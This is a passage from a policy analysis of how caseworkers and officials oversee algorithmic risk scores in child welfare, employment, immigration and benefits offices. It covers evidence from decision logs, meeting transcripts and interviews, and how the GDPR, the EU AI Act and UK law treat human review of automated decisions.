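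Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives a more favourable account. It states that the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk referrals fell by 83 per cent, from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and that the gap in removals fell by 73 per cent. Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures are 65 and 48 per cent. The two removal figures measure different things, because the county counted removals only among families it investigated, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted them among all referrals. The county runs the tool and Vaithianathan's centre developed it, so both have an interest in the result. The lower figures come from the journal article, which gives its methods in full.

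Cheng and Chouldechova found that, while the fault lasted, staff investigated Black families 3.5 percentage points more often than white families shown with the same score. The difference almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for the fault, which had underestimated scores more often for Black families and overestimated them more often for white families. After the county repaired the software, a new difference of 5.5 points appeared, but it shrank to under one point when the researchers adjusted for the allegations and other features of the referral.

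Whether to adjust for those features is partly a question of values. Adjusting for the allegations is reasonable if Black families face more serious ones because they are in more danger, but it hides part of the bias if callers describe the same behaviour more harshly when a family is Black. The records contain only the allegation as someone entered it, so they can't show which explanation is true.

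Researchers also asked screeners how they thought about race and the score. Most said they had reduced disparities without intending to, by looking at a family's circumstances and not counting every old record against them.

### What else changed when the tool arrived

Differences in decisions before and after the launch may also come from other changes. Pennsylvania amended its child protection law in 2014 to widen the definition of abuse and the list of people who must report it. The opioid crisis mainly affected white communities, so it may have changed the mix of white families in the referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore controlled for the type of allegation, the type of caller, the children's ages and any concern about drugs or alcohol. They also checked that investigation rates for Black and white families had moved in parallel before the launch.

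Rittenhouse and colleagues had a better comparison for removals from home. The county must investigate every report of abuse as state law defines it, so the tool could not affect whether it investigated the families in those reports. The researchers used these families as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis, to allow for other policies that might have reduced racial disparities across the agency. The gap in removals still narrowed by 1.7 points among the discretionary referrals, although this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The method can't be used for investigation rates, because the comparison group's rate is always 100 per cent.

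Staff turnover can also look like deference. Junior screeners investigate fewer families than senior ones, and the difference is largest at low scores. As juniors replace seniors, the office will investigate fewer low-scoring families, and its decisions will match the scores more closely even if no individual has changed how they work. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked this by looking only at the seven screeners who had handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the launch. Those screeners' decisions also moved closer to the scores, so turnover was not the whole explanation. They then compared 2015 with the first seven months of 2016, both before the launch, and found little difference, so the change does not seem to have been under way before the tool arrived.

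These checks make it likely that the launch changed decisions, but the launch introduced more than a score. Staff also attended a three-hour training session, and closing some reports now required a supervisor's approval. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the approval rule was important, since the racial gap narrowed most among high-scoring referrals.

Because of the fault, only 891 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had the mandatory label between August 2016 and December 2017 did, according to the counts in the reanalysis. Staff investigated the referrals without the label about as often as those with it. The label may therefore have mattered less than the other changes, such as training that drew attention to family history, or the high scores that many of these families still had. But the families without the label may have been at greater risk, which would hide the label's effect.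 After allowing for underestimation in general, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a missing label lowered the odds of an investigation by about 20 per cent.

Analysts often try to isolate the effect of a rule like this by comparing cases on either side of its threshold, but De-Arteaga and colleagues decided against comparing referrals with removal scores of 17 and 18. The model's inputs are mostly counts and yes-or-no entries, so a small step in the score can reflect a substantial difference between families, such as an adult's jail record. A jump in investigations at 18 might then be due to that difference rather than the rule.

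The county also replaced the model in November 2018, revised it in January 2019 and had moved to a third version by that July. To compare families across the years, Rittenhouse and colleagues recalculated most of the scores with the third version. A family they class as high-risk in 2017 may therefore have appeared on the screen with a score of 15 and no label. Their estimates describe the effect of introducing the whole system, including its faults. To measure the effect of the displayed score alone, an agency would have to hide it in randomly chosen cases, as the Colorado trial did.

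### What a decision log should contain

Many of these disputes continue because the county did not record, or could not recover, some detail from when staff made the decision. An agency could avoid most of these gaps cheaply by planning its log before launch.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The exact score or label on the screen, when it appeared, and whether anyone opened it | Comparing decisions with what staff saw, and not with a later calculation |
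| The model version and a copy of every input at that moment | Reproducing a fault, and recalculating scores without information that arrived later |
| The screener's judgement before seeing the score, their recommendation afterwards, and the supervisor's decision | Telling agreement from deference, and finding out who made an override |
| The specific fact behind each override | Checking whether staff knew something that the model had missed |
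| Which records the screener opened, and when | Testing whether a score replaces the search through the file |
| The allegation, type of caller and legal category at the time of the decision | Comparing similar referrals, and leaving out those on which staff had no choice |
| Coded identities and experience of the screener and supervisor, the number of calls waiting, and how the referral was assigned | Separating the tool's effect from turnover, workload and the allocation of hard cases |
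| Dates of changes to the law, thresholds, training and software | Keeping other changes from looking like effects of the score |
| Later reports, removals and serious injuries, including those of families whose reports staff closed | Finding missed cases as well as unnecessary investigations |

The copy of the inputs would have helped most in Allegheny. Researchers could have used it to identify which entries were wrong on each referral, and to compare families with similar records whose scores the fault had affected differently. A record of the screener's first judgement would have provided the baseline that the 60 and 30 per cent figures lack, although asking for that judgement can change how people decide.

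Records of opened files would also help explain how staff coped with the fault. Before the tool, the county expected screeners to review a family's history but had no way to confirm that they had. If the screeners who investigated families the tool had scored too low had usually opened the records containing the missing entries, that would be good evidence that they found the information themselves. If they had opened nothing, the caller's account probably led them to investigate.

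A log like this holds sensitive information about families, many of whom have done nothing wrong, so the agency needs to decide who may use it and how long to keep it. Deleting records protects families but limits later research. Rittenhouse and colleagues could not use abuse referrals from before 2015 as a comparison group because those records had been expunged. The log is also a way to monitor staff. If managers use it to discipline screeners who open too few files, screeners may start opening files without reading them, and the log will no longer show who checked the score.

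## Recorded meetings and interviews with caseworkers

A decision log can record which files a screener opened, but not what she and her colleagues said when the score appeared. To learn that, researchers have recorded meetings, sat beside staff at work and interviewed them. These studies are small and can show how staff reason about a score, but because none of them followed the children afterwards, they can't show whether the reasoning led to good decisions.

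### What teams said in Douglas County

The most direct evidence comes from Douglas County, Colorado, during the trial that randomly determined which teams could see the score. The county videotaped some of its screening meetings, and Martin Eiermann, Christopher Wildeman and two colleagues analysed the transcripts. The 41 usable recordings, out of 52, covered 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams that could see the score.

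Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, though some took one minute and others 40. They began with the family's history, including the parents' criminal records, then read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score had instructions to look it up only after this discussion, and to take it into account in their final decision. In a *decide-first display* like this one, staff form a judgement before they see the score. This should reduce anchoring, but it also gives the team a decision to defend.

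When the score matched the decision, the team noted the match and went on to the next referral. One caseworker said a low score "sounds about right". The researchers found no one who questioned a score that agreed with the team. A matching score is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the team and the model both draw on the family's past contact with the agency. The same gap in those records could lead the team to judge a family safe and the model to give it a low score.

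Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated staff. One team that could not decide about a complicated referral looked up the score, but it was an 8, which didn't help them decide. A caseworker in another discussion called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also displayed the estimated chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, which was under 5 per cent for every score below 9. Staff discussed only the score and never the percentage, and seem to have treated the scale as running from "close" to "investigate", with doubt in the middle. The percentage would not have settled the team's decision, since a low chance of removal doesn't make the caller's allegation harmless, but it would have given them more information than the score alone.

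Teams talked most about the score when it contradicted them. They usually kept their decision and blamed the difference on a fault in the tool. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the parents' problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Another argued that a score was too high because the child was living with a new step-parent and the score counted old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight. In four cases, teams justified closing the report by saying that the family was already in contact with social workers or the parents had been referred to a counsellor. State rules allow staff to deal with a new concern as part of an assessment that is already open.

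Some explanations of scores were based on mistaken beliefs about the model. One caseworker suggested that the score would have been 1 if the family had not had several entries in its criminal justice record, but the Douglas model did not use parents' criminal records. Staff had read those records a few minutes earlier, which is probably why they assumed that the model used them.

### A decision that changed

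The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. One was a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. The child had lacerations, and whoever assessed them could not rule out abuse. The team had decided to close the report before it looked up the score, which was 16.

One caseworker now said that the lacerations kept her "on the fence". A colleague replied that they could have come from scratching. The first caseworker said this was her difficulty, because nobody had ruled out another cause. The team reversed its decision and sent the report for investigation.

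The model did not use the current report, so the score contained no information about the lacerations. The score seems to have changed how much doubt the team would accept. That can be a sound use of a score, because an ambiguous injury is more worrying in a family whose history already suggests a higher risk. The team may also have anchored on the score, or feared having closed a report with a 16 on file. The transcript is consistent with all three explanations. Nothing in it shows that the score was mistaken, so the case is not evidence of automation bias.

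In the other case, the team had decided to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said she was uncomfortable with closing it, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to investigate both together.

### Why a missing association proves little

Wildeman and his co-authors also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate as scores rose. They found no significant association (coefficient −0.02 per point of the score, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), and took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions.

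The test is too imprecise to support that conclusion by itself. The coefficient comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an investigation change with each point. Its 95 per cent interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from about −0.10 to 0.06. Scores of 1 and 20 are 19 points apart, so the odds at 20 could be from one-sixth of the odds at 1 to three times as high. If teams investigated 40 per cent of the children who scored 1, the rate for those who scored 20 could be from 9 to 67 per cent.

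Even a precise result would not have settled the question, because staff can use a score to choose better among families with the same score without investigating more of the high-scoring ones. This may have happened in Larimer County. The wider Douglas trial compared teams with and without access to the score, and found that teams with access were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

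A score can also influence a team before anyone looks it up. Douglas staff often guessed the score as a game, and they expected long histories to produce high scores. If a team leans towards investigation because it expects a 19, and then finds a 19, the transcript will make it look as if the team decided independently and the score merely confirmed the decision.

Staff knew that researchers would study the recordings, and one staff member told a colleague, "this is why they're watching us". They may have followed the procedure more closely than usual, or tried harder to show that they could think for themselves. The researchers considered self-censorship unlikely because staff chatted freely about their personal interests, but staff could do that and still be careful about a tool they knew was on trial. The recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction, before staff had time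 to form habits.

### Learning the Allegheny tool by guesswork

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny, where the tool had been in use for about five years by then. The researchers also watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions. Most of the findings therefore come from what staff told them.

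Like staff in Douglas, staff in Allegheny generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14 and overrode high scores that seemed to reflect something other than danger. In one case, a child's father had raised the score although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had reported each other so often that the number of reports had probably raised the score. GroupLens quotes an Allegheny worker who thought that a prison term served ten years ago had nothing to do with a family's present situation.

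All four supervisors and several screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One supervisor said a high score could turn an "iffy" report into a definite investigation. One screener found the tool helpful for reports of dirty homes, where a screener's own standard of housekeeping might distort their judgement. Another was more likely to follow the score when in a hurry, as theories of limited attention predict.

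The county published detailed documents about the model but deliberately told its own staff little about it. The designers feared that staff who knew how it worked would manipulate the entries to get the score they wanted. Staff therefore experimented by betting on the next score, discussing surprising scores across their desks, and running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

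They learned a good deal from this, but some of it was wrong. They correctly believed that earlier reports and younger children raised the score. They also believed that larger families scored higher, but the model gave more weight to additional parents and alleged perpetrators and lowered the score for additional children. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then saw the score rise after new allegations were added to an existing case. A supervisor once saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the entries. Such surprises led some staff to consider the tool unreliable.

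Secrecy about how the score was calculated also did not keep staff from influencing it. One participant believed, without knowing, that the type of allegation counted, and was reluctant to enter too many allegations for fear of raising the score unfairly. The county wanted to prevent this kind of behaviour.

More training might help, but Douglas County's experience suggests that one session is not enough. Its compulsory three-hour course explained that the score left out the current report, yet some staff still admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used. Several Allegheny workers asked for a display of the people and records that had contributed most to each score. A screener would then not have to guess whether the jailed father's record had counted.

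### Monitoring and the fear of review

Staff who understand a score and disagree with it may still follow it to avoid trouble. Allegheny's analytics team held monthly meetings to discuss how often staff overrode the "mandatory screen-in" label. The staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed did not know what rate managers would accept, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months. One participant, who had helped a colleague decide how to handle a minor allegation with a high score, explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement.

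This could explain the tentative sign of commission errors in Allegheny's records. If so, teaching staff about the model's limits would do little to prevent these errors, because the staff who make them already doubt the score. Managers would instead have to change how they treat disagreement.

The procedure for overriding the label added to the pressure. The designers hoped that writing down reasons would make staff reflect and would reveal errors, but staff found it tedious. Some reported apparent mistakes, received replies explaining why the score was right, and gave up reporting. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before. Some had stopped expecting anyone to listen, so an analyst who saw only the falling number of overrides might wrongly conclude that staff had come to trust the tool.

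Other colleagues pushed in the opposite direction. Investigators complained to one supervisor about visits that seemed unnecessary, and the supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them another visit. Making a tool advisory evidently does not remove the fear of review. In Douglas, where no score set a default, one team that decided to close a report still worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score".

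People's views of this kind of scrutiny may depend on their position. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two counties and watched staff use a screening tool. Supervisors in particular valued the tool's score as a source of extra information and accountability. But practitioners also said the score could conflict with the referral's content or legal requirements, and was hard to use in group decisions.

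### Staff who changed the inputs

Caseworkers at a Wisconsin agency dealt with unwelcome recommendations by changing the information that produced them. Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha spent two years studying the agency for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, which draws on 80 team meetings and 20 interviews. The agency is a private contractor that takes over cases after state investigators confirm maltreatment, so its staff make decisions about children already in the system rather than about new reports.

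The state requires the agency to use an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). A caseworker answers its 104 items with information from the foster parents, first within 30 days of a child's arrival and then every six months. An algorithm turns the answers into recommended mental health services, a level of foster care, and a rate of pay for the foster parents.

Caseworkers changed answers on the assessment when they thought the results would be wrong. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. The assessment covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. They also exaggerated children's needs to increase low payments, because foster parents who could not afford to continue might give the child up. Some foster parents pressed for this simply to earn more.

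Saxena and Guha describe much of this as "repair work", the extra labour of making a faulty system serve families. As a result of this work, the agency sent some children to therapy they did not need, and its data no longer reflected the children's real condition. The payment formula also penalised good care, because a child who improved had lower needs at the next assessment, which reduced the payment.

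Counting overrides would not reveal any of this. A caseworker can choose entries that produce the recommendation they want and then accept it every time, so perfect agreement would not show that they trust the tool or defer to it. This is easier with CANS than with the Allegheny model, which takes most of its information from databases. But tools that rely on workers' entries are widespread. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls them "operator driven" and reports that about two-thirds of American states use a version of one, Structured Decision Making.

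The same Wisconsin staff were much happier with an assessment called 7ei, which the agency built around its own methods for helping children who have experienced trauma. Teams scored each case in seven areas at special meetings, and the agency provided continuing training and expert advice. Saxena and Guha credit 7ei with better outcomes, but their evidence is mainly the views of staff, most of whom were experienced. The tool also makes no single prediction, so staff never had to choose between its forecast and their own. Its success shows that caseworkers will adopt a tool that suits their practice, but not that similar training would help them judge when a risk score is wrong.

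### Reasons given before and after the score

One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed any recommendation the screener made. Yet the researchers watched the same person decide to close a report, see a high score, and recommend an investigation instead. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory label. This is a single case, but it is a reason not to rely on staff's word that a score does not influence them. They may sincerely misreport how they decided, like the pilots who "remembered" cues that had not been there.

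Remarks recorded during a meeting are better evidence, but they too can come after the decision. The Douglas teams explained away a score of 19 after they had made a decision and seen the score. Their remarks may explain why they did not change their minds, but not necessarily why they made that decision.

A transcript preserves the order in which people spoke, so an analyst can check whether the team raised a fact before or after it saw the score. If the team had already noted that the child did not stay with the parent whose record looked alarming, that fact could have shaped its first decision. If someone raised it only after the score of 19 appeared, it may have been an excuse, or the score may have prompted a useful second look. To tell these last two apart, the analyst would need to know whether the fact was true and whether the team would have mentioned it after a low score.

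Written records have a similar weakness. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares the ratings that caseworkers in Washington State entered on a risk assessment form with their own notes on the same cases. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk in 31.5 per cent of cases. Some of these differences may be innocent, for instance if the worker completed the notes later, when the danger had passed. But an agency that asks staff to select a reason for each override should not assume that the reason fully describes their thinking.

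### When it is right to set a score aside

A call screener has to decide whether the caller has described something that the law allows the agency to investigate, and whether a child may be in danger now. The scores, however, forecast removal from home. An Allegheny supervisor gave the example of a 15-year-old who may score high because the family has used many public services, when the only allegation is truancy. If the law gives no ground for a visit, closing the report is correct even if the score is perfectly accurate.

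Another Allegheny worker objected that the agency's involvement would itself raise the chance of removal, because only the agency could take a child from home. On this view, staff who followed a high score would help cause the removal it predicted. The objection has some force, since a family that nobody investigates is less likely to lose a child, whatever happens in the home.

Neither argument justifies ignoring the score in every case. In discretionary cases the law permits either decision, and a family's long-term risk is relevant when the immediate evidence is unclear, as it was with the lacerations. Some of the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed accepted this in principle but did not know how to combine a two-year forecast with a current allegation. They neglected the score partly because they had not been adequately taught how to use it.

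Staff in the two counties gave reasons for departing from a score, and how good those reasons are depends on the facts behind them.

| Stated reason | Good grounds for departing | Poor grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The allegation is not abuse or neglect in law | The caller has given a clear account and nothing in it meets the legal test | The account is vague, and another call could clarify it |
| The records are old | The parent has since had years without trouble | An earlier investigation looked into the same problem, which has continued |
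| The score counts the wrong adult | Staff have confirmed that the adult has no contact with the child | Staff are guessing which records the model used |
| The parents keep reporting each other | Investigators found nothing before, and the new report adds nothing | Staff assume that a hostile caller must be lying |
| The family already has a social worker | That worker learns of the new allegation and acts on it | Nobody passes it on |
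| The score is in the middle | The other evidence is clear enough to decide the case | Staff take the score to mean that the child is safe |

The Douglas teams thought that relying on history made scores too high for families with long records and too low for families with none, so they were not simply looking for reasons to close reports. But they were biased in when they raised the point. They questioned the old records only when the score differed from their own judgment, even though a 19 that matches a frightening report rests on the same records as a 19 that contradicts a mild one.

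## Cases from employment, immigration and benefits offices, and the law on human review

A caseworker may have good grounds for rejecting a score and still follow it because her office has made disagreement slow or risky. Office rules shaped decisions in this way about unemployed people in Poland, migrants in the United Kingdom and parents claiming childcare benefit in the Netherlands. Officials in all three countries had the power to depart from the computer's output, but not always the time or information to use it. The difference between having that power and being able to use it also matters in law, because a person's right to challenge a decision can depend on whether the official who signed it actually made it.

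### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The software took the answers to eight of its 24 questions, such as age and time out of work, from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the closest answers from a fixed list. The software turned the answers into points and recommended a profile. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, could not use any of the regular programmes, and most offices had little else to offer them.

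Counsellors could change the recommended profile but rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report ministry figures showing that staff changed it in 0.58 per cent of cases and that only about half of counsellors had ever changed one. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), date these figures to the first six months, when almost a third of offices made no changes. Changes probably became more common later but stayed below 4 per cent.

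One reason counsellors accepted the profile was that they had to type a justification if they changed it, but didn't have to explain accepting it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska note that this took time and that the ministry could inspect every change. The software displayed a notice, highlighted in green, reminding counsellors that it registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by researcher Jędrzej Niklas, adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

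Staff also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. At that speed, a counsellor would have learned little that could contradict the score.

The tool's accuracy is a weak explanation for the low rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues obtained documents on how the ministry had built the tool and found that it relied on unreliable data and a misapplied statistical model. The ministry had also adjusted the scoring so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into profile II and 20 per cent into each of the others. A person's profile therefore depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted in each group. According to AlgorithmWatch's summary of its review, Poland's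 Supreme Audit Office judged the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling tool useless in their daily work. Counsellors may still have seen little point in correcting a profile, because money for training and job schemes was short and a better profile did not guarantee a place.

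A 2019 survey asked staff from 190 offices what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Fifty-eight per cent said they mostly or always changed it, and 33 per cent said they mostly did not or never did. These answers are hard to reconcile with so few changes unless staff seldom had doubts. If "mostly" means three times in four and "mostly not" means one in four, staff changed about 59 per cent of the profiles they doubted. A change rate of 4 per cent would then mean they doubted only about 7 per cent of all profiles. The short interviews may have given staff little reason for doubt, or staff may have overstated how often they acted on it.

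The number of changes also understates counsellors' influence, because they chose most of the answers. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" for one with poor hygiene. Some counsellors also chose answers to steer the result, as caseworkers in Wisconsin did with their assessments of foster children. The system would have recorded a steered profile as an accepted recommendation.

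The government abolished the tool in 2019 for reasons unrelated to how staff used it. In *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) held that parliament could not leave a minister to decide which personal data the profiling would use. The Tribunal found nothing unconstitutional in the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. The minister said people could ask the office for a new assessment, but in practice they depended on a counsellor to notice and correct a mistake. The judgment did not settle whether the counsellors' review had been adequate.

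### The Home Office's recommendations

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search its records and recommend what officials might do next about a migrant's case. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year seeking details through freedom of information requests. Training materials it obtained mention recommendations about bail conditions, removals from the country, and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens.

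Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials had to explain their decision when they rejected a recommendation, but not when they accepted one. They also had longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. The group argues that both rules push officials towards accepting recommendations, particularly when they have targets to meet and a backlog of cases.

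The extra time needed to reject recommendations could add substantially to a working day. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to accept one and ten to reject one. Her work would take 56 minutes longer if she rejected ten of them than if she rejected two. An official who is behind on her target might reject only the recommendations that are plainly wrong and accept those she only doubts.

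Requiring officials to explain why they reject a recommendation discourages them from departing from the rules on a whim, and it can alert developers to a faulty rule, as the designers in Allegheny also hoped. But accepting a recommendation to remove someone from the country is at least as serious as rejecting it, and a requirement that applies only to rejections will not show why an official accepted a bad recommendation. An office could ask for a short reason either way, though busy staff might soon paste the same sentence into every acceptance.

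The Home Office has defended the tool in general terms. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quoted the department's explanation in a decision on a freedom of information request. The department described IPIC as part of a programme of "business rules", which apply fixed conditions to records and recommend the next action for officials to consider. It said this saves staff from searching for the next case and leaves more time for casework. In November 2024 the Guardian reported the department's position that a human remains responsible for each decision. Neither reply addresses the unequal paperwork, and a person can be responsible for a decision without having examined it.

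Privacy International is campaigning against the tool, and its account is one reading of the disclosed papers. It describes an incentive to accept recommendations, but gives no figures for how often officials do so or how often they are wrong. The Home Office has refused to disclose exactly which actions the tool recommends, arguing that migrants could use the information to manipulate the system. This makes it harder for outsiders to measure the effect of the rules.

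### Dutch reviewers without an explanation

The Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk classification model in 2013 to select childcare benefit claims for checking. The model learned from past claims, and one factor it used was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Officials then reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no information about why the model had given a claim a high score.

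A reviewer who sees only the score cannot check the grounds for it. If she could see that a claim scored highly partly because the mother was not a Dutch citizen, she could object that nationality is not evidence of fraud. If the score reflected a sudden rise in the hours of childcare claimed, she could ask the nursery for its records. Without the reasons, she has to search the whole file for whatever might have raised the score.

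Such a search can easily seem to confirm the score. Many honest claims have a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and a reviewer who assumes the computer has found a real problem may mistake a small error for that problem. In the Netherlands this mistake was very costly, because the authorities often demanded back a full year's benefit over minor faults. This account of how reviewers reasoned is an inference, since Amnesty's finding concerns the information they received, not how they made each decision.

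The lack of explanations was only one cause of the scandal. The authorities applied the repayment rules harshly, courts upheld that approach for years, and investigators pursued some parents as a group because they used the same childcare agency. Many families would have suffered under these policies even if every reviewer had fully understood the model. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

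### Why a low override rate explains so little

A low override rate could equally mean that the tool is good, although it is often taken as a sign of automation bias. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override ten. In the first, 12 recommendations are wrong and staff catch ten of them. In the second, 200 are wrong and staff also catch ten. Both offices have an override rate of 1 per cent, but staff miss two mistakes in the first and 190 in the second.

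An agency that knew it was like the second office would still not know why. The cause may have been automation bias, but staff may also have lacked time to look for contrary evidence, or may have known that the advice was wrong and accepted it to avoid writing a report. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) notes in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. Her study of the Polish tool found that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology also shaped how staff supervised it.

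To tell the explanations apart, an agency would need evidence beyond the rate itself.

| Possible reason for few overrides | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The advice is accurate | Caseworkers who have not seen the advice reach the same conclusions on a random sample of files |
| Automation bias | Staff accept wrong advice even when they have opened the contrary records and have time to think |
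| Time pressure | Overrides of wrong advice rise when caseloads fall, with no change in the tool or the rules |
| A costly override procedure | Overrides rise when the office drops the written reason, or requires one for acceptances too |
| Staff steer the inputs | Entries cluster just above or below the points needed for a category, or differ from the interview notes |
| A correction would not help the client | Staff override more often where the other category leads to a real service |

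More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A Polish counsellor who spent four minutes on an interview might have missed some errors and decided that others were not worth the paperwork to correct. The available figures do not show how many of the 99.4 per cent of profiles that were accepted each cause explains, but they make it unlikely that accurate advice was the main one.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

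Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a benefit would normally be a significant effect. The law allows exceptions, for instance where national legislation authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. Because the right covers only solely automated decisions, an agency might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result.

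Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An official who approves a list of names each morning would not meet this standard, even if she had the option to reject them.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain and delete data about her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only produced scores, and that the lender made the decision.

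The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not have the information to give her one.

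The judgment concerned a private company and its customers, so it is less certain that it applies to a score that an agency produces for its own staff. But the reasoning seems to carry over. If officials nearly always follow a score, a court could treat the score as the decision, even if an official signs the letter.

A court applying SCHUFA asks how much weight the score carried. This differs from asking whether staff showed automation bias, because they can draw strongly on a score that is right. But lawyers, like researchers, would have difficulty proving reliance from a low override rate, because staff might have decided the same way without the score. In Poland, a court would also have had to consider that counsellors chose 16 of the 24 answers, so the process was not fully automated, however rarely they changed the result.

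### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against a type of decision. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

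Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because teaching the NASA students about such errors reduced only one kind. An agency could also teach every caseworker what automation bias is and still allow only five minutes per case.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Enough time could count as support, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or limits how many cases one person may review.

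High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and several used in migration and asylum. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide source of duties on human review in benefits offices.

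Some scoring tools will stay outside the AI Act even after that date, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Dutch model would probably meet the definition because it learned from data. The Polish tool, which affected access to help for hundreds of thousands of people, probably would not, because it added up points that officials had assigned. Article 22 of the GDPR does not depend on this distinction, since it covers automated processing of any kind.

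### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

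The new rules generally permit significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The rules are stricter when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. Similar provisions cover law enforcement.

The British regulator's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, written before the change, says that for review to be meaningful, reviewers should actively check a recommendation and not apply it routinely. They should weigh it against all the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance also warns that automation bias, or a system that staff cannot interpret, can make their review meaningless.

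The boundary matters for IPIC because the tool, according to Privacy International, uses data about health and vulnerability. The stricter rules could therefore apply if officials merely approve its recommendations. If their review is meaningful, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. This gives the Home Office a legal interest in describing the review as meaningful, while Privacy International has an interest in showing otherwise. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) announced a formal complaint to the ICO in August 2025, alleging that migrants are subject to automated decisions without adequate human review.

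Officials record a written reason each time they reject the tool's recommendation, which is evidence that they sometimes disagree with it. But they need not record any reasoning when they accept a recommendation, and people are more likely to challenge those decisions. The department may then struggle to prove that anyone considered the case, even if someone did.

### Authority, time, information and competence

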